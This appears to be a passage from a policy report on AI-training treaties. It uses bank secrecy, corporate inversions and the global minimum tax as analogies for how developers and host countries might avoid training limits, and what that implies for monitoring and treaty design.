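On 29 December 2025 Meta announced that it had bought Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry said in January that it would check whether the deal complied with its rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. On 27 April 2026 China's main planning agency announced that it had prohibited the purchase after a foreign investment review, and told the companies to undo it.

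Meta and Manus unwound the deal. By June, Meta had cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to stop using it, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026). In August, Manus told users that it would delete some data created since the purchase, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). AsiaOne, which is outside China's state media, confirms the separation in *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Manus declared itself independent again on 1 September, with its founders still in charge.

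Changing its legal address did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach. Long after the company had left, China still treated the technology and the people who built it as subject to Chinese authority. Beijing cancelled Manus's sale to Meta, and Meta complied, even though it is an American company worth far more than Manus. But Beijing apparently let the move itself stand, and Manus remained free to work from Singapore as long as it didn't belong to Meta.

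The timing makes the case less reassuring for a treaty. China gave its order four months after the purchase, and the companies took another four to separate. In those eight months, a developer with a cluster could have completed two 100-day training runs. Engineers also keep what they learned from each other, even after the companies return shares and delete customer data.

Members would probably respond faster if a frontier developer tried to leave, since they would already have decided that its work was dangerous. The developer would also find it harder to leave quietly, because it would have to find another 290,000 chips, whereas Manus could leave by laying people off and registering a company.

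### Why American developers are already looking abroad

Local opposition to data centres in the United States gave American companies a different reason to build abroad in late 2026. People complained about noise, water use and electricity bills. Voters supported limits on data centres in 53 of the 54 local ballot measures that Ballotpedia had counted by 20 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Wants To Ban Us Firms From Building Overseas Data Centres* (2026). Eurasia Review's *Technology Injunctions*, an opinion piece, counts only 41 measures but also reports that voters supported limits in all but one.

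More than 500 American moratoriums, or temporary bans on building data centres, were in place or under way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump wants to ban US companies from building overseas data centers*. Goldman Sachs calculated that moratoriums could delay up to 45% of planned American data centres, according to Sunnucks's *Data center diaspora*. Construction is still unlikely to stop, because the country had about 3,000 data centres running in April and another 1,500 in planning or construction, according to a Pew Research Center count reported by the Hungarian news site 444.

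Some developers have begun to spread their operations across more countries. Google's parent company announced a $15 billion data centre plan for Malaysia on 4 November, the day after the US midterm elections, and Google also has a €13 billion project in Finland. Anthropic wrote in the papers for its stock market listing that it was looking at sites around the world to "reduce concentration risks" in the United States.

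Training is the easiest work to send abroad. Companies like to run chatbots near their users because the chatbots have to answer within seconds, but a training cluster can be 10,000 kilometres away without users noticing. Stanislav Kazanov, a consultant whom Sunnucks quotes, thinks training centres are more likely to leave than other data centres, and names Malaysia, India, Canada and Mexico as possible destinations. But he expects companies to try friendlier American states, federal land and sites with their own power plants first. Arnold Platz, who runs a recycling company for AI hardware, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus".

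These companies are putting large clusters in countries that might not join a treaty, though none of them is trying to escape a limit on AI training. If the Americans left, the host country would keep the buildings and the power lines.

President Trump told reporters on 20 November that the United States would not allow its companies to build data centres in other countries because China would take them all, and he mentioned the Finnish project with disapproval. But he also said, "If they do that, they can," adding that they would pay a "tremendous tax", according to The Post Millennial's *Trump will NOT allow US companies to build overseas data centers*.

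As of early December, Trump's ban on US firms building data centres overseas looks more like a threat than a policy. Trump said he hadn't told his staff about it beforehand. The Vanguard USA's *Trump Says U.S. Firms Can't Build Data Centers Overseas* (2026) reports that the White House summary of the briefing did not explain how a ban would work. Only Congress can impose taxes, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. The Standard's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* notes that companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty already build and operate data centres abroad.

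A real ban would keep some American chips out of potential havens, but it might not cover the Gulf. At Oxagon, the Saudi company DataVolt will own and operate the data centre and foreigners will only rent space, so an American company there would not have built anything. Unless the government also limited chip exports to foreign owners, other countries could build the same clusters and rent them to American companies that couldn't get a permit at home.

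### What a host would gain and what it would risk

Gulf governments want data centres because they expect to earn less from oil one day. Data centres would let them sell electricity as computing power. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, also promises that Stargate UAE will connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's best models. But projects this large need customers. EnterpriseAM reports that Humain wants to sign them up before it builds, so that it can use their contracts to raise money and depend less on its shareholder. Such a company might be tempted to accept a developer that other countries had turned away.

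The rent from a frontier developer would be poor compensation for losing the host's other tenants. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 700 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, the developer would pay $1.4 billion, which is less than 5% of what Stargate UAE costs to build. In exchange, the host would risk its supply of new chips and its other tenants, most of whom come from treaty countries if the United States has joined. The deal would still look bad to the host if the developer offered several times the market price.

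A share in the finished system might be worth much more than rent. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power could reasonably give up a few billion dollars of business for it. It would still have to survive the months of training without its allies. The UAE would be taking a risk by defying Washington then, because its campus is next to a base that houses American troops and the country relies on air defences to protect the site.

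Countries that want advanced AI must increasingly choose between two groups. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a declaration in which governments promise to cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips and data centres. The UAE joined in January 2026. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, to be based in Shanghai, and presents it as a way to share AI with developing countries and agree on common rules.

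A government could probably belong to both the American group and China's organisation, since neither is a military alliance. It would have more trouble getting the best hardware from both, as the UAE's promise about its ties with China shows. The American group currently has more to offer a haven, because its members make nearly all the advanced chips and China can't make enough for itself. China's organisation would become much more useful if Chinese factories caught up.

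If the United States and China both joined a treaty like MIRI's, a haven could no longer exploit their rivalry. If China stayed out, a host that lost its American supplies could ask China to replace them, and China might agree in return for access to the data centre.

For now, the countries with enough hardware to be havens are also the ones that depend most on the United States, because they relied on it to get that hardware. Countries that already defy Washington, such as North Korea and Iran, have few AI chips. Dependence on the United States will offer less protection as chips accumulate in the Gulf, because a host with a million H100-equivalents in place could complete a forbidden run without further deliveries. Inspections should therefore be agreed on before the chips arrive.

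### Moving a company, a training run or a few researchers

A whole frontier company could not move abroad before a treaty's members had time to respond. Even with a willing host, it would wait more than a year for a data centre, and its home government could stop it at several points by refusing an export licence, freezing its accounts or arresting its executives. It would probably also lose most of its customers. A slow, legal move before a treaty began is more plausible. A company could open one foreign site after another until most of its chips were abroad. Diversification of the kind that began in 2026 could lead to this even if nobody planned it.

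Moving one training run takes much less than moving the whole developer. If a country outside the treaty already has a suitable cluster, the developer can send its data there in days and run the job remotely or with a small team on site. A run of 10^27 FLOP would need all of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW for almost five months. The other tenants would notice at once, and treaty members would have time to act.

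A run of 10^26 FLOP would attract far less attention. The 50 MW that Humain has reserved for its unnamed American customer could complete it in about two months. From outside, it would look like an ordinary tenant using its rented space. To prevent it, members would depend on the host letting someone check what the tenant was doing.

A small group of researchers can leave most easily. Twenty people need only plane tickets, and they can take their knowledge without copying any files. They would achieve little in a country without chips, but they wouldn't need a gigawatt campus. Humain's first 6,000 B300s could pass the 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft in about two days and perform 5 x 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

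That is a twentieth of a 10^27 FLOP run. If better algorithms keep cutting the necessary compute by two-thirds every year, the same 6,000 chips could produce a model as capable as today's 10^27 FLOP run in a little under three years. The researchers who left would be looking for those algorithms themselves, though with fewer chips for experiments than they had at home. Treaty monitoring limited to companies and very large data centres could easily miss them.

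## Bank secrecy: where the money went when some tax havens signed

Money can leave a country even more easily than a few researchers can. In 2009 the governments of large economies pressed tax havens to sign treaties on sharing bank information. Some havens signed far more than others, so economists could measure how much money moved to those that had signed few. This shift is the closest measured case to what might happen if an AI treaty covered only some of the countries with large data centres.

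### How a secrecy haven works

If a French resident keeps her savings in a French bank, the bank reports her interest to the tax office, so she can't easily avoid the tax. Under the old rules, she owed France the same tax on interest from a Swiss bank, but the bank reported nothing, and French officials learned about the interest only if she declared it. People use secrecy havens to hide income, whereas companies mostly use havens to book profits where the tax rate is low.

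Many customers added a shell company, which has no business of its own. A Panamanian shell could own the Swiss account, so that the saver's name didn't appear as the account holder. Almost a quarter of all bank deposits in tax havens belonged on paper to somebody in another haven, according to Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?* Wealth held offshore equals about 7% of the world's annual output, and before the reforms of the past decade its owners hid more than 90% of it from tax authorities, according to Parrinello (2026), in *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*

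Small states have the most to gain from this business. If foreigners keep $100 billion in a country's banks and pay 1% a year in fees, the banks earn $1 billion. That is a tenth of a $10 billion economy, but less than a two-thousandth of France's. A small state also has few taxpayers of its own who might use the same secrecy to evade its taxes.

But most small states aren't havens. Dharmapala and Hines, in *Which Countries Become Tax Havens?* (2009), found that about 15% of countries were tax havens, and that these were usually small, rich and well governed. A typical country with fewer than a million people had a 26% probability of being a haven if its government was as good as Brazil's, and 61% if it was as good as Portugal's. This is probably because savers want working courts and a government that won't take their money. A frontier developer would want much the same from a country that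 hosted its weights.

### The campaign of 2009

In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days all of them had promised to sign, and by the end of the year the world's havens had signed more than 300 treaties. The G20 declared that the era of bank secrecy was over.

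The treaties were weak because they required a haven to provide information only on request. French officials had to name a particular taxpayer and already have a documented suspicion, so they couldn't ask Switzerland for a list of French customers. The United States made only 894 requests under more than 80 treaties between 2006 and 2010, although one Swiss bank admitted having over 19,000 American customers with undeclared accounts.

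Twelve treaties per haven also left most of the world uncovered. Johannesen and Zucman calculated that a complete network between 52 havens and about 220 countries and territories would take around 11,000 treaties. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens. These treaties counted toward a haven's target but gave nothing to the countries that were losing tax.

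A French scandal shows how a customer could respond when a tax haven signed. In August 2009 France and Switzerland agreed to exchange bank information on request. Over the next few months, somebody taped one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million with her wealth manager. He thought it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to give France information. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

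### Following the deposits

To find out how many others had the same idea, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from banks around the world. These showed how much the residents of each country kept in the banks of 13 havens, in every quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. The two economists compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty with pairs that didn't, using an equation of this form:

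log(deposits) = β x (1 if the pair has a treaty, otherwise 0) + pair effect + quarter effect + error

The pair effect accounts for lasting differences, such as the French habit of banking in Switzerland, and the quarter effect accounts for events that hit every haven at once, such as the financial crisis. β then measures the change that followed a treaty. For treaties between a haven and an ordinary country, β was −0.1156, so deposits fell by about 11%.

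Some of these deposits belonged to companies, which the treaties didn't threaten. If tax evaders owned half of the money, which the paper describes as likely, their deposits fell by about 22%. Even a small risk of discovery made some people move their money, but most left it where it was.

The money that moved mostly went to other havens. For a country like France, each additional treaty with a haven raised French deposits by an average of 1.2% in the havens that still had no treaty with France. The increase was 1.8% in those that had also stayed out of an EU scheme for taxing the interest of European savers. The additional treaty had no effect on French deposits in havens that already had a treaty with France.

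Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the OECD's standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%. Jersey lost roughly $100 billion, or about 4% of all haven deposits, and Hong Kong gained about $65 billion, or 2.5%. These sums include companies' money and declared savings, so the amount that tax evaders moved is uncertain.

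It is also uncertain how much of the shift the treaties caused. Deposits that banks place with each other, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, didn't change when a treaty was signed, and this supports the result. But after allowing for everything that changed from year to year in each saver's country and in each haven, there was still a modest fall in deposits after treaties but no detectable shift to other havens. Hong Kong may have gained some of its deposits for other reasons.

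Few customers seem to have left their money in place and started to declare it. In Switzerland, the one haven with good figures, European customers declared only 10% to 20% of their interest, and a treaty made no measurable difference. The OECD counted almost €14 billion of extra tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. From this, Johannesen and Zucman estimate that people disclosed about $350 billion of assets, out of some $6 trillion that households kept in havens.

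### From requests to automatic reports

The United States had meanwhile begun to put pressure on foreign banks directly. Its Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which Congress passed in 2010, requires them to identify their American customers and report the accounts to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, whoever pays it interest, dividends or certain other income from the United States must withhold 30% as tax. A bank that refused and received $200 million of such income a year would lose $60 million, even if few of its customers were American.

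A bank can't easily get around this by routing its American investments through another bank, because banks that comply must withhold the tax from payments to banks that don't. A large international bank also can't simply give up American investments and dollar business. FATCA took effect in 2014, and by 2022 the United States had agreements with 113 countries on how their banks would report.

Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. In July 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard, modelled on FATCA. Under the standard, a bank works out where each customer is resident for tax. Once a year it reports foreign residents' balances, interest, dividends and proceeds from selling investments to its own country's tax authority, which forwards the data to the customer's home country. It does this whether or not anyone suspects the customer. If a shell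 company holds the account, the bank is supposed to identify and report the people behind it.

The first countries began collecting the data in January 2016 and exchanged them in September 2017. By 2025, 125 tax administrations took part, including those of most of the important havens. A country normally has to supply data in order to receive them, which keeps out some poor countries whose tax offices can't collect the information or keep it secure. The standard has no equivalent of FATCA's 30% tax.

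### How much automatic reporting achieved

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2018) compares deposits in havens with deposits in other countries between late 2014 and late 2017. After a haven passed its law on the standard, deposits there by residents of EU and OECD countries fell by 11.9% relative to those elsewhere, or about $46 billion in all. The version published in 2020 gives the fall as 11.5%.

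That is hardly more than the 2009 treaties achieved, but it understates the effect on the people the standard targeted. *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) separates households from companies. Household deposits in havens fell by 28.5%, while companies' deposits didn't react. The fall lasted, whereas the effect of the earlier treaties faded after a few years. Some households still moved their deposits to havens outside the system.

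Deposits are an imperfect measure because a customer can leave the money in a haven and begin paying tax on it. Worldwide, offshore wealth did not fall, and much of it stayed where it was, but tax offices could now see it. Researchers who worked with the Danish tax authority estimate that the standard closed about 70% of the gap between the tax Danes owed on offshore wealth and what they paid, as Parrinello reports. Denmark's result may be better than most, since other countries receive poorer data or have fewer officials to use them.

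The remaining gaps are mostly in what the standard covers and who does the reporting. It doesn't cover real estate, and about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, around $45 billion, went into British property. Fifty countries have promised to share data on real estate, and 75 on cryptocurrency, with the first exchanges expected in 2028.

Customers can also avoid being reported by misstating what their company does. Banks must report the owners of a passive company, which mainly holds investments, but not those of an active one, which does ordinary business. The customer declares which kind it is, and the bank has little reason to challenge the declaration. In a sample of 16 countries, companies and other entities held 48% of the reported wealth, and active ones held about half of that. Many of these are surely real businesses, but nobody knows how many.

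Some banks can pass their reporting duty to others. Leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man showed that it didn't have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. Funds, trust companies and wealth managers had to report it instead, and the customers themselves controlled some of these. In havens that enforced the standard strictly, the amount of money returning to its owners' home countries rose by up to 73%, but where enforcement was weak, researchers found no response. Overall, Parrinello writes, havens report about 40% less wealth than economists think they hold.

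The largest gap in the standard is the United States, the world's biggest financial centre, which had not joined as of January 2026. It receives much more information through FATCA than it gives in return. Casi and colleagues found that after the standard took effect, deposits by EU and OECD residents in American banks rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to those in other non-haven countries. That is more than havens lost, so not all of the money can have come from them, and Casi and colleagues caution that the standard may not explain the whole increase. But they found no similar rise in other countries that might have attracted the deposits.

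The United States had the most power to make other countries report, and was therefore also able to stay out. An AI treaty would have the same problem if the United States used its control over chips to hold other countries to a limit but let its own companies train freely. The American rule on rented chips already has a similar gap, because it doesn't cover data centres in the United States.

### Why the last haven is the hardest to close

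Each haven that gives up secrecy leaves more customers for the rest. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012) argue in *Fighting multiple tax havens* that closing havens one at a time can therefore cost more than closing them all at once, and that the process may never finish. Their 2010 working paper gives the full model.

Suppose two havens, A and B, compete for savers from a country that taxes wealth at 2% a year. Each haven has loyal customers, with $100 billion in total, who would not use any other haven, perhaps because they speak its language. Another $300 billion goes to whichever haven charges less. Neither can charge more than 2% a year, because savers would then do better keeping their money at home and paying the tax.

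A haven can always ignore the $300 billion and charge its loyal customers the full 2%, which earns it $2 billion a year. It could earn more by cutting its fee a little to attract the $300 billion, but its rival would do the same. In the model, this competition pushes fees down until each haven earns, on average, only the $2 billion it could have made from its loyal customers alone. If A closes, B has no competitor and can charge 2% on $400 billion, which earns it $8 billion a year.

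Now suppose the high-tax country offers to replace a haven's lost income if it closes.

| How the country proceeds | A must receive | B must receive | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One offer that pays only if both close | $2 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| A first, then B | $2 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |

With both havens closed, the country can tax the whole $500 billion and collect an extra $10 billion. If it makes the havens a joint offer, it keeps $6 billion of that. Closing them one at a time uses up the entire gain, and its savers lose the low fees they had when the havens competed, so the country would do better not to start. Closing only A doesn't help either, because B then takes all the mobile money and charges more for hiding it.

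The joint offer works because neither haven can hope to be the last one open. It could fail if each haven refused because it expected the other to, but a small payment to any haven that accepted alone would prevent this. If joint offers are impossible, Elsayyad and Konrad recommend starting with the haven that has the most loyal customers. Governments had mostly signed treaties with smaller havens.

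The model uses payments, but threats work similarly. A sanction that cost a haven $3 billion a year would persuade B to close while A was still open, but not once A had closed.

Events after 2009 partly fit this theory. Money moved to havens with few treaties, which gave those havens a reason to sign as few as possible. But more than a hundred countries, including Hong Kong and Singapore, later adopted the Common Reporting Standard without having to be paid. They faced political pressure, which isn't in the model, and most of them joined within a few years of each other, which is fairly close to joining all at once.

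### Would training move the way deposits did?

Hardware is unlikely to shift suddenly, as deposits did after 2009. A bank in Hong Kong could accept another billion dollars by changing a few entries in its accounts, but once a data centre's 30,000 chips are all in use, its owner needs land, power, more chips and a year or more of building work to expand it. The Common Reporting Standard treats ordinary businesses more leniently than investments, partly because their premises and staff make them harder to move.

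Rented computing is much closer to a bank deposit, because a developer that loses access to chips in Malaysia can within days send its data to any other data centre with free capacity. If a treaty covered only some of the countries that rent out chips, developers who wanted to avoid it would probably fill the spare capacity in the other countries first.

Operators there could then charge more. A data centre that rents out 30,000 H100s all year at $2 an hour each takes in about $530 million. If it were the last place that accepted forbidden training, and developers bid $10 an hour, it would take in $2.6 billion. The host government would then have a stronger reason to stay outside the treaty, just as members were trying to bring in the last few countries. MIRI's draft could run into this problem because other countries would join one by one after the United States and China. Members could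 reduce it by asking the Gulf states, Malaysia and other countries with many chips to join at the same time, and by offering benefits only if all of them accepted.

However, unlike the last secrecy haven in the model, the last AI haven could not take over the whole market. If members stopped selling it chips, it could raise its prices but not its capacity. This would limit the number of forbidden training runs, though one might still happen.

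Access to chips gives members leverage over a data centre, somewhat as access to dollars gives the United States leverage over a bank. But a bank receives American payments every day, so FATCA's penalty would reduce its income from investments it already holds. A data centre that can't buy new chips can still use its old ones.

Members might do better to use both chip supply and access to finance as leverage. Most operators borrow from international banks and take payment through them, so a financial penalty could hurt a data centre even if it needed no more chips. The penalty would have less effect on a haven whose government had paid for the data centre.

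The history of bank secrecy also suggests that automatic reports work better than inspections on request. Challenge inspections, like the information requests of 2009, work only if someone already suspects the right place. Members could instead sell chips only to operators that report every large customer's use, wherever the data centre is. These reports would need independent checks, because an operator could describe a training run as ordinary work, just as a company that only holds investments can call itself an active business.

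The reports would also have to arrive much faster. If they followed the timetable of the first exchange under the Common Reporting Standard, a 100-day training run that started in January would have been over for about 17 months by the time members learned about it.

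## Corporate tax: companies that change their legal seat, and the global minimum tax

Companies can avoid tax without hiding their profits by changing which country has the right to tax them. American companies did this for decades through inversions. In an inversion, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Corporate Inversions* (2017), a US multinational becomes foreign under American tax law through a merger, although its old shareholders still own more than half of the combined company.

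Until 2018 the United States taxed its companies at up to 35%, including on foreign profits once they brought the money home. A foreign parent owed American tax only on what the group earned in the United States. It could also lend money to its American subsidiary, which then deducted the interest from its taxable profit.

In early inversions, many of the new parent companies were in Bermuda or the Cayman Islands, which had no corporate income tax, and little or no economic activity moved there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Expatriation, Inversions, and Mergers* (2015). Later deals usually involved a real merger, but the business could still stay where it was. Medtronic, a medical device maker, moved its legal seat to Ireland in 2015 after buying a smaller company there, and continued to run its operations from Minnesota.

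### How the United States decided who had really left

In 2004 Congress made the new company's tax treatment depend on who owned it. If the American company's old shareholders kept 80% or more, the law still taxed the new company as American, wherever it was registered. If they kept at least 60% but less than 80%, the law treated it as foreign, but for ten years the company couldn't use certain deductions and credits to avoid American tax on assets it moved abroad. Below 60%, neither rule applied.

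These percentages determine how large a foreign partner the company needs. If an American company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders' stake drops below 80% only if the partner is worth more than $25 billion, and below 60% only if it is worth more than about $67 billion. A company could no longer leave just by setting up a mailing address in Bermuda. It could also leave if it had substantial business in its new home country. The Treasury at one point required 10% of the company's operations to be there, then raised the requirement to 25% in 2012.

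Companies then found ways to influence the percentages. An American company could shrink before the merger by paying its shareholders a large dividend, or choose a partner with a lot of cash. On 22 September 2014 the Treasury announced that it would ignore many of these dividends, and part of the value of a partner whose assets were mostly cash and investments. In November 2015 the Treasury made it harder to put the new parent in a country where neither company was based.

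In April 2016 the US Treasury stopped counting the part of a foreign partner's size that came from buying American companies in the previous three years. The drug company Pfizer was then planning a $160 billion merger with Allergan, an Irish-registered company that had grown through such purchases. Pfizer's shareholders would have owned about 56% of the combined company, but the new rule would have counted their share as more than 60%. The companies cancelled the merger within two days.

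News accounts and statistical data reviewed by the Congressional Research Service (2017) suggest that inversions declined after these rules, but they didn't stop. Johnson Controls, an American manufacturer, completed its move to Ireland in September 2016, with its shareholders owning about 56% of the merged company. A year later, the Congressional Budget Office still expected further inversions and profit shifting to reduce corporate tax revenue by 2.5%, or $12 billion, in 2027. Congress then cut the tax rate to 21% in December 2017, which removed much of the reason to leave, so it is hard to say how long the Treasury's rules would have worked on their own.

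A treaty that bound companies by their place of registration would have the same weakness as American tax law before 2004. A developer could register a new parent company in a haven, keep its offices in California and rent chips in a country outside the treaty. Members would need to write the stricter test into the treaty from the start, because they might not have twelve years to improve it.

An ownership test would help, but it suits AI developers less well than drug companies. A developer worth $500 billion would need to merge with a company worth more than $125 billion to bring its existing shareholders' stake below 80%, and few havens have a company that large. But a government investment fund could put in that much money, so the treaty would need something like the 2014 rule on cash. The new shareholders might also be genuinely foreign, and then the company would no longer be covered,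 even if every researcher still worked in San Francisco.

A simpler test would be where the managers and researchers work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration proposed treating an inverted company as American if its former US shareholders owned more than half of it or if it was managed and controlled from the United States. Congress didn't pass it. A treaty could use both tests and add a third, under which any developer registered in a member state when the treaty is signed stays bound for several years after it leaves.

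### Shifting profits without moving the company

Most multinationals never needed an inversion because they could move their profits instead. Suppose a group transfers a patent to its subsidiary in a haven. Its French subsidiary then pays the haven subsidiary to use the patent and deducts the payment from its taxable profit. The group makes and sells the same products as before.

*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) measured profit shifting by comparing the profits of foreign-owned and local companies. In several low-tax countries, foreign multinationals' subsidiaries were about ten times as profitable as local firms. An earlier version, from 2020, found that outside the havens, multinationals' subsidiaries were less profitable than local firms, so the gap isn't because multinationals are better businesses. It also found that local firms in havens earned about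 the same as local firms elsewhere, so the gap isn't because havens are better places to do business.

Tørsløv and colleagues attributed the excess to profit shifting and estimated that multinationals shifted 36% of their profits to havens. American multinationals shifted twice as much as others relative to their foreign earnings.

Studies of individual companies have found much less profit shifting. World Commerce Review's *Balancing profit shifting and investment* reports that, on average, taxable profits fall by a little over 1% when a country raises its tax rate by one percentage point. It argues that these studies underestimate the problem because they miss the many multinationals that shift all their profits. The 36% estimate is therefore contested, but even people who prefer the lower figures agree that companies shift a lot of profit.

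A company can't move AI training just by changing its legal seat, so a treaty that regulates data centres needs rules about companies mainly to cover training in places where the treaty has no inspectors.

### A tax designed for countries that stay out

In October 2021, more than 135 countries and territories agreed on a global minimum tax, known as Pillar Two, for multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If such a group pays less than 15% on its profit in some country, another tax makes up the difference. A group can't avoid the minimum tax by splitting into small subsidiaries, because the €750 million threshold applies to the whole group's revenue.

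The designers knew that some havens would refuse to charge 15%, so they gave three sets of countries the right to collect the difference. The host country can collect it first. If it doesn't, the country of the group's parent company can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

If a group earns a profit of 100 in a haven that taxes it at 5%, it pays 5 there, which is 10 less than the 15% global minimum. The table shows who collects the remaining 10.

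| Who has adopted the rules | Haven receives | Parent's country receives | Other countries receive | Group pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The haven | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| The parent's country, but not the haven | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Only other countries where the group operates | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the third case, the other countries divide the 10 according to each one's share of the group's employees and physical assets. Suppose only Germany and Japan apply the backstop, and Germany has 75% of the group's employees in the two countries and 60% of its physical assets. Germany's share is the average, 67.5%, so it collects 6.75 and Japan collects 3.25. If Japan stopped applying the backstop, Germany could collect all 10.

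This largely removes a haven's reason to refuse. If it keeps its 5% rate, the group still pays 15%, and foreign governments collect the other 10 percentage points, which the haven could keep by adopting the top-up tax itself. The last haven to keep bank secrecy could expect to earn the most, whereas the last to hold out against the minimum tax would mainly be giving revenue to other governments.

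Havens have largely behaved as this reasoning predicts. *Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) found that 14 of 22 havens had adopted the host country's top-up by 2026. It counts Bermuda among the other eight, although Bermuda introduced a 15% tax on large groups in 2025 that works in much the same way. Countries were also more likely to adopt the top-up if their main foreign investors came from places that would otherwise collect the tax.

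The tax havens Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large gains in revenue from the higher tax, according to a Financial Times report quoted in *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck 2026). Guernsey's treasury chief told the newspaper that fewer than 10% of multinationals were leaving because of it.

But the minimum tax is far from global. Of the 218 tax systems that Koch and colleagues had information on, only 33 had all three rules by 2026, and 155 had none. Most countries with the backstop are in Europe. China and India haven't taken substantive steps towards adopting any of the rules. A group can also weaken the backstop by keeping few employees and assets in the countries that apply it.

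### How havens still compete

A low-tax country can follow the 15% rule and give companies some of the money back. The international rules treat certain cash credits as income for the company, whereas they subtract an ordinary tax reduction from the tax it has paid. This makes a large difference. Suppose a haven charges 15 on a profit of 100 and then returns 10. As an ordinary reduction, this would leave a tax rate of 5% and another 10 to collect. As a qualifying credit, it raises the profit to 110 and leaves the tax at 15:

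15 / 110 ≈ 13.6%

The top-up is then only 1.5, so the group pays a net 15 + 1.5 − 10 = 6.5. Bermuda and Singapore have introduced or redesigned credits to qualify for this treatment.

The rules also exempt some profit, based on the group's payroll and physical assets in the country. If the exemption covered 20 of the 100 in the first example, the group would owe the top-up on 80 and pay 8 instead of 10. Governments object less to a company running a real factory in a low-tax country than to one merely holding a patent there. An AI treaty would need the opposite approach, because its members want to prevent real data centres from being built in havens.

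Havens might use similar accounting tricks with a training limit. A country could join the treaty and adopt its threshold, but undercount the computing used in a training run, for instance by treating further training of a finished model as ordinary use. Treaty members would therefore have to agree on both the limit and how to count FLOP, and let outsiders check the count.

### What the minimum tax has achieved

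The OECD (2026) estimates that the global minimum tax will eventually reduce profit shifting by 22.6% to 44.6% and raise the world's corporate tax revenue by 3.2% to 5.4% a year. The model behind these estimates accounts for the recent exemption for American groups. Even on the highest estimate, more than half of profit shifting would continue.

*MNE responses to the Global Minimum Tax*, an OECD working paper, gives some evidence of what companies did in 2024, the tax's first year. It compares groups just above the €750 million limit with groups just below it, before and after the tax began. The two sets of companies are otherwise similar, so a difference that appears afterwards probably comes from the tax. The larger groups' tax rates rose by an estimated 1.7 percentage points, and the study found no significant fall in their investment or employment.

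The OECD calculated from the change in tax rates that governments received an extra €79 billion to €109 billion, or 2.4% to 3.4% of all corporate tax revenue, according to El Economista's *La OCDE dice que el impuesto mínimo global ha elevado los ingresos* (2026). In *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD's Own Selling Points*, Michel (2026) notes that the extra revenue is about a third of what the OECD forecast in 2023. Michel, who works at the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours low taxes, also considers one year too short to rule out a fall in investment, and he is right, because companies plan factories years ahead.

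The minimum tax's first year can't be used to judge how well the backstop works, because by Koch and colleagues' count no country had it in force in 2024. Any effect the tax had that year came from host countries, parent companies' home countries, and companies that expected stricter rules later. The backstop, under which third countries act when no other country will, is the part of the system most relevant to an AI treaty, and it remains almost untested.

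### The American exemption

In January 2025 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. His administration objected most to the backstop, which could let other countries tax an American group on profits it made in the United States. In May, Congress considered extra taxes on people and companies from countries with such rules. In June the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups, and Congress then dropped the proposed taxes, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

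On 5 January 2026 the 147 members of the OECD-led group turned this into a "side-by-side" package. A multinational whose parent company is in a country with strong enough tax rules can choose to be exempt from the parent-country rule and the backstop everywhere. To qualify, a country needs, among other things, a corporate tax rate of at least 20% and a minimum tax of at least 15% on domestic profits, according to Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework*. Only the United States had qualified when the package was published.

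American groups still have to pay a host country's top-up, so a haven that has adopted one can collect the missing 10 in the earlier example from an American group too. If the haven hasn't adopted it, no other country can collect the 10 under the minimum tax, although the group may owe something under America's separate tax on foreign profits. Havens therefore have less to lose by refusing the top-up when most of their multinationals are American.

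The system had survived the exemption as of September 2026. Trump had dropped his threat to retaliate and several countries were still introducing the tax, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. In the same article, Zorka Milin of an American tax transparency coalition says the package "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. Tim Sarson argues in *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* that the conditions give other countries little chance of the same deal unless they have American-style rules. The exemption could still attract companies. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* suggests that some foreign groups might "invert" into the United States by moving their legal seat there.

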